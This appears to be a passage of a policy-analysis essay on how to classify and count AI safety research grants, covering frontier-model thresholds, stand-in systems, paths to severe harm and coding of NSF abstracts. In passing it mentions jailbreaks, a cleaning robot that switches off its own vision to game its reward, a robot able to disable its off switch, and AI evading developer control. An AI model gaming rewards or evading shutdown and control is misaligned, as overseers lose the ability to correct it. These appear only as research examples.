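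A coder could instead rely on the term the applicant uses. One of CSET's grants pays for research on the access that auditors need to "frontier models", and that phrase is clear enough to classify the grant. But applicants have an incentive to use fashionable labels, and "frontier" has other meanings, as the title of the NSF theory award shows.

### How a threshold ages

The state of the art can change completely during an award. NSF's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, which uses small autonomous cars, runs from December 2023 to November 2026. If another team had proposed to study GPT-4 over the same three years, the model could have fallen behind the state of the art before the award ended.

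When the award began, GPT-4 had been the most capable model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, for most of a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4's capabilities were no longer exceptional by the time the award ended.

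| Rule | What the abstract must reveal | GPT-4 in December 2023 | GPT-4 in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | The kind of system | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Compute above 10²⁵ (EU) | The model, so that its compute can be looked up | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Compute above 10²⁶ (California) | The same | Fails | Fails |
| Capability near the best of the year | The exact model and the date of the experiments | Qualifies | Fails |

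The EU threshold identifies frontier models at first but later includes models that are well behind the frontier. California's threshold would have excluded GPT-4 when it was the leading model. No fixed threshold can avoid both errors for long, because the compute used to train the largest models has been growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year, a trend that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects forward to 2030. At that rate, compute would grow by a factor of about 97 (4.6³) over a three-year award, so a threshold that matched the largest model on the first day would be about 1% of the largest model's compute on the last.

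Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above California's threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission must amend the EU threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and EU governments. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions.

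If a legal threshold rises in 2027, awards drop out of the grant total even though no agency has cut funding. The analyst should therefore name the version of the threshold and use it for the whole series. With a capability rule, the analyst should judge each model as it stood on the award's start date and not revise that judgment later.

### Why "frontier only" would leave out most university work

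Very few models meet any reasonable definition of the frontier at a given time. By Epoch AI's count, the historical median is three notable models a year that use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. A stricter classification could count only research on frontier-scale systems, on the grounds that the newest dangers appear there, but it would exclude research on all other models.

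University researchers mostly work with smaller models. Of the papers that Dong and colleagues dated to 2023 or later, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model. The median size was 8 billion parameters. Across the whole collection, 12,198 papers used models with 7 billion parameters and 4,605 used models with 70 billion. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so it easily passes the Commission's rough test of generality. The EU's upper threshold is 14 times higher than that amount of compute, and California's is about 140 times higher.

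Other fields look similar. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that researchers used Llama models most. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reported that only 21.2% of recent language-model papers in the research track of a leading software engineering conference relied exclusively on commercial models, compared with 40.5% in the industry practice track.

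Dong and colleagues also found that 47.8% of papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which is a serious objection to the claim that academics are cut off from the frontier. But many of those models were well behind the best when the papers appeared, and a team can use GPT-4 to grade the answers of the small model it is studying. The figures also count papers, some by company researchers, rather than grants, so they don't give the share of awards that a frontier-only rule would remove. I think "most" is a fair guess for universities.

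Cost is one reason for the pattern. NSF notes that large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, which makes them hard to investigate without a lot of computing. The other reason is access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. Interpretability researchers, for instance, need to see the numbers inside a model, and companies don't release those for their best systems. A frontier-only rule would therefore exclude much of this work, which depends on smaller, open models.

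Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) say in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to this work.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. A rule that admitted any model within a year of the frontier would therefore be much less strict, but the coder would still need to know which model a team will use.

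### A default, and what it costs

Generality is the best default, because it is the only definition of the three that a coder can usually apply from an abstract. The rule could read:

> The project studies an AI model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks without being retrained for each one, or a class of such models. Size, age and release status don't matter.

A second column can record whether the abstract mentions frontier systems, with "unclear" as an allowed answer. Readers who want the narrower figure can then roughly estimate it.

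Under this rule, the total includes research on small and outdated models, and some of the findings may not hold for larger ones, so "frontier AI safety" would be the wrong label for it. The rule also becomes less selective each year as researchers in every field move from specialised models to language models. More awards will qualify, and the total can rise even if interest in severe harm has not grown. Publishing the share of all AI awards that study general-purpose models would show how much of a rise comes from this shift, but it would require coding awards unrelated to safety.

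### Stand-in systems

A literal reading of the rule excludes research on a stand-in system, a small or simplified system that researchers study in order to learn about more powerful ones. Some of the best-known early safety research was of this kind, or looks like it in hindsight:

- The 2017 work on learning from human preferences used Atari games and simulated robots.
- Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model, began with work on image classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues in 2013.
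- In feature visualisation, researchers adjust an image until it excites one part of a vision network as strongly as possible, which shows what that part responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published the standard account in 2017.
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, set out five research problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, switch off its own vision.
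- Some theory studies no existing system at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a mathematical model of a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it is unsure what its human wants and treats the human's decision as information.

Under a strict clause, work on a small system would qualify only if the abstract names the larger system the work is meant to inform. A loose clause would require only that the method could extend to that larger system.

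| Early work | What its abstract refers to | Strict clause | Loose clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences in games | Sophisticated reinforcement learning systems | Fails | Passes |
| Adversarial examples | Neural networks for recognising images and speech | Fails | Passes |
| Feature visualisation | Neural networks that process images | Fails | Passes |
| *Concrete Problems* | "Cutting-edge AI systems" | Passes | Passes |
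| *The Off-Switch Game* | AI systems as their capabilities improve | Passes | Passes |

The last two meet the strict clause only if "more capable AI" counts as naming the larger system. It has to count, because nobody in 2016 could have named a general-purpose chatbot.

The strict clause would have wrongly excluded early examples of two major lines of safety research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were on human feedback and 19 were on reverse-engineering the inside of models, so the two lines together made up well over half of the companies' published safety research.

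But this test uses only famous successes, so it can only reveal what a clause wrongly excludes. The loose clause passes because it admits almost anything, including Sarkar's work on driverless cars. Feature visualisation shows how hard it is, even for an expert, to judge whether a method will extend to other systems. A coder in 2017 would have had to correctly predict that its aim of reading a network's internal features would carry over to language models, and that its technique of gradually adjusting the input would suit pictures much better than words.

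The strict clause has its own weakness, because boilerplate could satisfy it. NSF (2023) introduced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme by saying that AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and enter high-stakes settings. One of the resulting awards, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, opens its abstract with nearly the same words. If a passing reference to larger systems were enough, a project on almost any machine could qualify by adapting a sentence from NSF's announcement.

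A workable clause has to ask for a link in the planned work:

A project that studies another system, or no existing system, can also qualify if it meets two conditions. According to the abstract, the findings must be meant to inform work on general-purpose AI or on AI more capable than any existing system, and the planned work must address a feature of that AI. General remarks about the growth or importance of AI are not enough.

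Theory about a named class of general-purpose models can qualify without the clause. Examples are NSF's award to Harvard for *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety* and the award on the mathematics of generative AI.

Awards that pass only the loose clause can go on a separate line, "possible stand-ins", outside the main total. The North Carolina State award on the robustness of machine learning in general belongs there. Leaving these awards out should reduce the main total only modestly for recent years, because a team that wants to learn about language models can now study a small one directly, which already qualifies. Before about 2020, researchers had few general-purpose models to study, so a count that goes back that far should always show both lines.

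### Studying a model and using one

The opposite hard case is a project that mentions a language model but doesn't study it. For example, a biologist might use GPT-4 to extract species records from old field notes. The abstract names a general-purpose model more precisely than most safety abstracts do, but the project studies the distribution of species.

Confusion between models used as instruments and models under study could be widespread. Dong and colleagues count every model a paper used, in either role, and GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 papers. A search of grant abstracts for "GPT-4" or "large language model" would also mix the two roles.

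A coder classifying a grant can ask whether the research question would still make sense if a competent human assistant did the model's job. A biologist's question would, so the model is a tool. A question about jailbreaks would not, because the model is the system being studied. A project that uses a language model to find flaws in power grid software does not qualify under this test because it studies the software, even though it may well prevent severe harm.

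Sometimes the model is one component of the system studied. *Assuring LLM-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a conference poster and not a grant, deals with machines that a language model helps to run and the dangers the model adds. Those dangers would disappear if a human replaced the model, so a grant for such work should qualify. A project that only tested the machine's brakes should not, even if a language model wrote the test plan.

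If the biologist's team also builds a method for predicting when GPT-4's records are wrong, part of the work is about the model's reliability. The project passes the first condition if the abstract lists this as an aim. It would almost certainly fail the second, since a mistaken record of a beetle could not plausibly lead to severe harm.

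## What counts as a plausible path to severe harm

The second condition of the two-part test is that an award must address a plausible path to severe harm. A path is a chain of events that starts with something a system can do or a way someone uses it, leads to a failure or misuse, and ends in harm above the count's threshold. An award addresses the path when its planned work, if successful, would make one of the steps less likely or the harm smaller. Building a more powerful model doesn't qualify, however dangerous the model might be, because the count measures efforts to reduce danger.

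### Two chains, step by step

For a jailbreak of a language model, the chain could run like this:

1. A model has learned enough biology from its training text to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but its developer has trained it to refuse.
2. A user finds a jailbreak, and the model answers.
3. The answer gives the user expert help that they couldn't have found elsewhere.
4. The user makes the pathogen and releases it.
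5. Many people die.

Step 3 is the most doubtful, because libraries and the web already hold much of what a model knows about pathogens. But people who build these models take the chain seriously. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter warning that biological weapons have been out of most people's reach because they lack the knowledge, and that AI may change this, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The signatories wanted lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop the chain at step 4.

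Research on jailbreak defences addresses step 2, and its abstract doesn't have to spell out the other four steps. NSF's award 2442716, on foundation models, can therefore pass despite its vague wording, because a defence that works whatever the user asks for would block weapon recipes as well as insults. A filter that catches only insults would not address step 2.

The second chain begins with a hiring tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a filter that favours applicants who live near the job and so excludes people of colour.

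1. An employer uses a model to shortlist applicants, and the model prefers people who live nearby.
2. Few people of colour live near the workplace, so the model rejects most of those who apply.
3. Qualified applicants lose jobs and earnings.
4. Other employers buy the same tool, and the losses add up.

This chain is much easier to believe than the one about weapons, but the harm at the end may not be severe. Suppose the tool costs 250,000 applicants an average of $5,000 each. The total loss would be $1.25 billion, which is above the threshold for catastrophic property damage in California's frontier AI law, but it wouldn't count under that law.

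### Choosing a threshold

That law is SB 53, which also supplied one of the definitions of a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of the text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

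- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Hiring discrimination meets this definition's threshold for the amount of harm but fails almost all its other requirements. Lost wages probably aren't "property", the losses come from thousands of separate decisions, and discrimination isn't on the definition's list. It still wouldn't qualify if the thresholds were lowered to ten deaths or $10 million.

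The list also leaves out accidents. If a language model that helped run a power grid made a mistake and 60 people died, the model would probably have done none of the three things, so the risk wouldn't count as catastrophic under the law. An analyst who uses California's figures should therefore not adopt its list of conduct. The law's exception for public information is more useful because it deals with the doubt about step 3 of the weapons chain. It excludes harm from information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

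The figures are somewhat arbitrary. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which keeps a bibliography of research on global risks, uses roughly 10 million deaths as its threshold for "catastrophic". Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 100 would reclassify hardly any grants, since abstracts don't estimate death tolls, but raising it to 10 million would exclude most cyberattacks and chemical weapons, though an engineered pandemic could still qualify.

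*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes developers' safety frameworks as policies on catastrophic risks. These frameworks tend to list kinds of harm. Nvidia's list, in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), is broader than most. It covers four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, and "at-scale discrimination", which includes unlawful discrimination.

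Research to remove racial bias from a language model that screens job applicants addresses a severe harm under Nvidia's list but not under California's definition. The boundary between severe harm and ordinary fairness research therefore depends on which list the analyst adopts, as does the classification of research on AI-written propaganda. Nvidia's list would still exclude some fairness research, such as work on a simple résumé ranker, because it applies only to frontier models. It also doesn't specify how many people must be affected for a harm to be "at scale".

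Nvidia's scoring system doesn't account for the number of victims. Simkin and colleagues score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, which measures how hard the hazard is to detect and predict. Severity is the sum of ratings for how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts. A hazard with a very low probability can therefore score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, even if it would kill millions. Hiring bias that is very likely (4), permanent but gradual (2 + 0.5), hard to detect and uniform (1 + 1) scores 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. Engineers may find such scores helpful for comparing hazards within a product, but a grant analyst can't use them to determine which harms are severe.

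The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, uses a wider grouping of misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks (effects on society as a whole). Malfunctions would cover the power-grid accident that California leaves out. But the groups are based on how harm arises rather than how large it is, so malfunctions also include a chatbot misquoting a shop's refund policy. A count using this grouping would still need a threshold for severity.

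| Rule | Weapon attack that kills 60 | Grid accident that kills 60 | Biased hiring by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 in full | Severe | Not severe | Not severe |
| SB 53's figures only | Severe | Severe | Not severe |
| Nvidia's list | Severe | Not listed | Severe |
| CSER's threshold | Not severe | Not severe | Not severe |

#### Lists and open-ended tests

US policy on dangerous biological research has recently moved from a list to a more open-ended test. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that, under the main category of the 2024 policy, a project needed both a listed agent and a listed outcome, such as increased transmissibility. The lists covered more than 80 agents and toxins and nine outcomes, according to the University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. In July 2026 the *United States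 Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy. It drops the list of agents and keeps a list of seven outcomes, but adds that the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". It gives examples of these, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but sets no numerical threshold. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and an earlier suspension of such research stays in force until the guidance and a new review system are in place. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to impede work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Some scientists who support tighter regulation also fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules,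 as SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported.

The same trade-off applies to counting grants. A list of dangers is easy to apply but misses any that its writers didn't foresee. An open-ended test catches those too, but it depends more on the coder's judgment.

The US government's policy does contain a good definition of what makes an outcome plausible. People with relevant expertise would have to expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They needn't be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely doesn't count. With California's figures, the second half of the test could then read:

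If the planned work succeeds, it would reduce the likelihood or scale of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Experts in the relevant fields would consider the chain of events leading to that incident more than a remote possibility.

Few coders are experts in virology or power grids, so an analyst can have experts approve a list of paths to severe harm once. Coders can then match awards to the list, using an "other" category for paths the experts didn't think of. A separate column can record work on discrimination and manipulation at scale, so that readers who prefer Nvidia's boundary can include that work.

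### Judging the work or the motive

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, uses a much higher threshold for its own grants. Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and technical research that could help make that risk extremely low. Interpretability research, for instance, qualifies to the extent that it helps people analyse whether a system could cause such a catastrophe in new kinds of situations.

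Research on preventing autonomous vehicle collisions, or race discrimination by tools that predict reoffending, doesn't count by default. Either can count if it is part of a coherent plan to generalise the work and apply it to existential risk.

For example, a team might develop a way to make a tool that predicts reoffending ignore race, and then test whether the same method can remove a hidden goal from a language model. This counts as a plan because it includes the second experiment, whereas a sentence about the importance of fairness for future AI would not be enough. The institute can ask an applicant for details, but an outside analyst has to find the plan in the grant abstract.

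*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) collects research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It includes a paper only if the paper helps with the problem of making such AI turn out well and was motivated by that problem. This rule excludes papers that the researchers would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) later gave the same rule to crowd workers and language models as a classification task, which was difficult for both.

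Riedel and Deibel had practical reasons for the rule. The database was a side project, and far more papers are relevant to safety than they could collect. They also didn't want to require an explicit mention of transformative AI, because some researchers work at institutions where the subject would seem too weird.

A government that wants to know how much protection its money buys should count research that could prevent severe harm, whatever the researchers' motives. Companies now need jailbreak defences to sell their products, so researchers would write many papers on them even if nobody feared a catastrophe. A rule that counted only work motivated by fear of catastrophe would exclude those papers, even one that showed how to stop a model from helping to make a weapon.

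Motive is also hard to observe. A researcher who commented on the database noted that it included AugMix, a robustness paper with co-authors at DeepMind, but left out another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author. The omitted paper had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The commenter suspected that coders who have to judge motive fall back on an organisation's reputation. Riedel agreed that this could happen, and leaned towards leaving out all such borderline papers, whoever wrote them. Riedel also explained that "motivated" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, not to the researchers' private reasons. That is much closer to a judgment about content, which suggests that even the people who wrote the rule found motive alone unworkable as a test.

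Applicants can game either kind of rule. Under a motive rule, they can add a paragraph about transformative AI, and Riedel acknowledged that explicitly discussing a connection might make a non-expert think it is stronger than it is. Under a content rule, they can add a disaster to the end of an ordinary chain of effects. For example, a proposal to sharpen street-camera images could mention terrorist attacks. A coder can guard against this by crossing out every sentence about why the work matters and checking whether the remaining tasks would still affect a step in the chain. This check doesn't help with a motive rule, because the crossed-out sentences are most of the evidence.

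### Putting the two halves together

Once coders have judged the system and the harm separately, an analyst can combine the answers in four ways. "Both" is the two-part test, which counts an award only if it meets both conditions. "Either" counts an award that meets at least one. "System only" and "harm only" each apply one condition and ignore the other. The table applies all four to five invented awards of $1 million each, using the rule above for severe harm.

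| Award | Both | Either | System only | Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop jailbreaks that get weapons instructions from a language model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Stop a biological design tool from proposing new toxins | No | Counts | No | Counts |
| Make a customer-service chatbot quote refund rules correctly | No | Counts | Counts | No |
| Remove racial bias from a language model that screens job applicants | No | Counts | Counts | No |
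| Make a road-sign classifier ignore stickers | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **$1 million** | **$4 million** | **$3 million** | **$2 million** |

The same five abstracts can therefore yield a total of $1 million or $4 million. Switching to Nvidia's list would move the hiring award into the severe harm category, which would double the "both" total to $2 million and raise "harm only" to $3 million. The other two totals wouldn't change, because they already include the hiring award.

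"Either" is the hardest to defend as a measure of work on severe risk. Three-quarters of its total here comes from awards that fail one of the conditions, and it gives a wrong refund the same weight as a new toxin. "System only" doesn't require coders to judge harm, but it would be misleading in a debate about catastrophes because the chatbot award counts as much as the weapons award.

The choice between "both" and "harm only" is closer, and it depends on awards like the second one. A biological design tool is an AI model that proposes new proteins or stretches of DNA. It fails the system condition because it can't write a letter or answer a tax question. But its path to severe harm may be shorter than a chatbot's, because it can design a dangerous biological agent itself, while a chatbot only advises someone who then has to do the work.

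The July 2026 federal policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy does apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent that came out of such research. Nextgov reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. Public money can therefore pay both for building AI tools for biology and for making them safer, but only the second kind of award would meet the harm condition.

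The choice between "harm only" and "both" depends on whether the question is about all AI or only general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute in effect uses "harm only", since its definition doesn't restrict the type of system. SB 53 has the structure of "both", because it covers only catastrophic risks from frontier models.

If an analyst publishes the "both" total and a separate line for severe risks from narrow systems, readers can add the two to get the "harm only" total. In the example, the separate line contains the $1 million for the biological design tool, and adding it to the "both" total of $1 million gives $2 million.

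## Coding an award from its abstract

Once an analyst has written down both halves of the two-part test, someone has to apply them to award records. Coding means reading each abstract and recording a decision about it, together with the words that support the decision. A coder can work in this order:

1. Draw a deliberately wide set of records.
2. Merge records that share an abstract, and add up their money.
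3. Record the object of study, and copy the words that show it.
4. If the object doesn't qualify, apply the stand-in clause.
5. Record the path to severe harm, and copy the words that show it.
6. Code each half of the test "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
7. Decide how much of a partly relevant award to credit.

### Drawing and merging the records

A coder can discard an irrelevant award in a minute but will never see one that the search missed, so the search should return many more awards than the final count includes. Even a search for the nine broad terms that the Federation of American Scientists used would miss *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project that NSF funded as part of a program on safe AI. Its abstract mentions "learning-enabled" systems and "deep neural network components" but none of the nine terms, not even "machine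 learning".

Adding terms such as "neural network", "language model", "generative" and "autonomous" would help, as would including every award from programs dedicated to safety, whatever words the abstracts use. If the search returns too many records to read, reading a random sample is better than narrowing the search, because an analyst can calculate sampling error but not how much a narrow search missed.

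NSF's database also leaves out other agencies' awards. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is paying for benchmarks that test the robustness of language models, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Anyone counting federal spending has to find such projects separately.

The next step is to merge duplicates. In a joint project, NSF usually gives each university its own award, with its own number and amount but the same abstract. The project on learning-enabled systems has award 2331937 at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and award 2331938 at Augusta University, whose share is $270,913. The same abstract also appears in award 2612141, worth up to $400,000. An analyst who treated these awards as separate projects would count one project three times, and two coders might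 give the same text different codes. It is safer to group records by abstract, code each group once, and then add up the money.

The third award needs checking before its $400,000 is added to the total. If a researcher moved to another university and took unspent funds along, one of the earlier awards may already include some of that money.

Copies of NSF records on other websites are easy to search, but figures based on them may be wrong. For *From Learning to Forgetting*, an award on how language models keep and lose what they learn, one site shows $487,997 and another shows $341,598. The first site's copy of NSF's award on the mathematics of generative AI breaks off partway through the word "mathematical". Amounts from different agencies also may not be comparable. The $363,790 listed for NIH's *Building Safety Guards into LLMs for Trustworthy Automatic Simplification of Medical Documents*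 (2024) covers a single year, while NSF's figures normally cover a whole award.

### What an NSF abstract leaves out

NSF publishes abstracts to tell the public what it is funding and why the work deserves the money. It judges proposals on intellectual merit (what they would add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how they would benefit society). Its abstracts end with a standard sentence naming both. Researchers therefore devote much of a short abstract to the importance of the problem, student training and benefits to the country.

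The details a coder needs may appear late in an abstract or not at all. In the abstract on learning-enabled systems, the test system, a "small-scale system of real autonomous vehicles", appears only in the third sentence from the end. A coder who read only the opening or a truncated copy would miss it.

The same abstract doesn't give the size of the neural networks or mention most of the systems the researchers later tested. At a 2025 meeting for NSF-funded researchers, the Augusta team reported tests on handwriting movements, a six-joint industrial robot, and image classifiers. For the handwriting, they replaced one network of 200 hidden neurons with several networks of 20, which were easier to verify.

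The image classifiers came from a study of compression, which shrinks a network to save memory and computing. The team wanted to know how far a compressed network could depart from the original in the worst case, which they defined as

ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖.

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two networks, x is any permitted input, and ρ is the largest difference between their outputs. The team tried eight compression methods on a small network that reads handwritten digits and a 16-layer network that classifies photographs. The abstract gives no sign of this work on the reliability of image classifiers. The omission doesn't affect how this award is coded, because neither a toy car nor an image classifier is a general-purpose system, but a similar omission in another abstract could hide work on a language model.

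Plans also change over an award of three to five years, while the abstract usually stays the same. Award 2612141 runs until July 2027 and still has the abstract NSF published for the project's start in 2023. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* credits NSF award 1942230, whose first two digits show that the proposal dates from around 2019. Text-to-image generators became widely available in 2022, so either the original plan was general enough to include them or the researchers changed direction.

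### Sentences to cross out

Many abstracts mention safety in sentences that don't describe the research. Coders already cross out statements of importance when they judge the harm path, and they should do the same when they look for the object of study.

Some of these sentences come from the funding program. Penn State's *A Curriculum for Watermarking AI-Generated Content* is a teaching project, but its abstract explains at length how its funding program supports national plans for cybersecurity and privacy. Others connect a project to government priorities. In NSF's $280,000 award *AI-Powered Autonomous Systems for Dynamic In-Air Operations*, the researchers want drones to touch moving objects in mid-air, for instance to refuel an aircraft. The abstract presents this as support for "national priorities in aviation safety".

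Statements about a project's benefits are harder to set aside because they may well be true. NSF's *Controlling Generative Models*, a $594,753 award to Cornell University, funds ways to control what chatbots and image generators produce. According to the abstract in NSF's record, the work "will advance the field of artificial intelligence safety", and it probably will. But the abstract's example of harm is a medical chatbot that gives incorrect health information, which is serious for a patient and far below a threshold of 50 deaths in one incident. NSF's *Logic and the Theory of Neural Language Models*, a $760,000 award, funds research on the limits of what language models can compute, and its abstract mentions safety guarantees only as a reason to learn which tasks a model can do.

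Technical words cause similar mistakes. The "RI" at the start of the Cornell award's full title stands for Robust Intelligence, an NSF program that funds many kinds of AI research. A search for "robust" that included program names would therefore return much work on other subjects. *Aligning Code-Generating Models with Formal Specifications* (D'Antoni, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Polikarpova, 2024) uses "aligning" to mean making a language model write code that meets a precise technical description.

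Researchers whom NSF funds to study AI safety use the word "safety" in different ways. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants defined safety in several ways. To a specialist in programming languages, it could mean type safety, which stops a program from, for example, treating a word as a number. For generative AI, it could mean not inventing facts, and for an autonomous aircraft, it could mean avoiding collisions.

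### When to answer "cannot tell"

Coders need words from the abstract to support either a "yes" or a "no". For the object of study, "no" means that the researchers identify a different kind of system and the project doesn't qualify under the stand-in clause. For the harm path, "no" means that the planned work is clear and wouldn't affect any step towards severe harm. "Cannot tell" is for abstracts that don't make clear what the researchers plan to do. Uncertainty about what other people might later do with the results isn't a reason to use it, since that applies to all research.

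An award counts toward the main total if both answers are "yes" and is excluded if either is "no". Otherwise, the result is "cannot tell". Because one "no" is enough to exclude an award, the coder can often classify it even when the abstract leaves out information. For example, an award to study a warehouse robot is excluded whether or not the coder can work out the harm path. The coder should still try, because a narrow system with a severe harm path belongs on the separate line for such systems.

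Copying out the words in the abstract that support each answer takes a few extra seconds and shows where the coder guessed. For example, a coder who answers "yes" to whether an award studies a general-purpose model, and copies out "learning-enabled systems" as support, will have trouble explaining why those words refer to such a model.

### A safety program with many objects of study

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is a good place to try the procedure because its name suggests that every award in it should count as AI safety. In the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

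Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total, and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. A count of government spending should subtract that money, and a count that combines public and philanthropic grants should include it only once.

The donor's label isn't a good guide to what the researchers study. Alur and colleagues note that most of the program's investigators come from control theory, formal methods (mathematical proof that software behaves as intended) or research on machines controlled by computers. NSF also ruled out proposals on securing systems against adversaries, so a project devoted to stopping jailbreaks wouldn't have been eligible.

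The talks by the program's investigators listed in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* covered robots that help older people live at home, autonomous vehicles in near-collisions, and networks that analyse connections between things. *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025) dealt with large pretrained models. A "task vector" is the change in a model's parameters after training on a new task, found by subtracting the original parameters from the new ones. Adding a weighted average of several task vectors to the original model can give it several skills at once.

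NSF's short summaries of the 11 projects in the first round are enough to test the object half of the rule. One project, from Harvard, concerns generative AI such as ChatGPT. Five concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids or other autonomous machines. The summaries of the other five don't identify a system. For example, the University of Wisconsin project will develop algorithms that detect unusual data "in the wild", which could apply to almost any system. So between 1 (9%) and 6 (55%) of the 11 projects have a qualifying object, in a program that NSF set up specifically for safety.

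The summary of one University of Pennsylvania project mentions only a framework for reinforcement learning, but the matching workshop talk was about "Vision-Based Robot Learners". The answer for that project is therefore "no", which reduces the maximum to 5 in 11.

### Eight awards, coded

The table shows the full test applied to seven real awards and an invented one. It uses California's figures for severe harm, which are over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

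| Award | Object of study | Path to severe harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing learning-enabled systems | No: "real autonomous vehicles" | No: "collisions to other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians" | No |
| Combining two approaches to learning | Cannot tell: "learning-enabled systems" | Cannot tell: "robust to extreme events" | Cannot tell |
| Theory of generative AI safety | Yes: "generative AI technologies like ChatGPT" | Cannot tell: "stray from their intended behavior" | Cannot tell |
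| Trustworthy machine learning | Yes: "language models" | No: "group fairness" | No |
| Platform for interpretability | Yes: "large language models" | No: "reveals the systems' internal computations" | No |
| Unlearning | Yes: "LLM unlearning" | Cannot tell: "unsafe instructions" | Cannot tell |
| Language models at a nuclear reactor | Yes: "large language models in critical infrastructure" | Yes: "before any recommendation reaches an operator" | Yes |
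| Court prediction tool (invented) | No: "a model that predicts missed court hearings" | No: "unequal error rates" | No |

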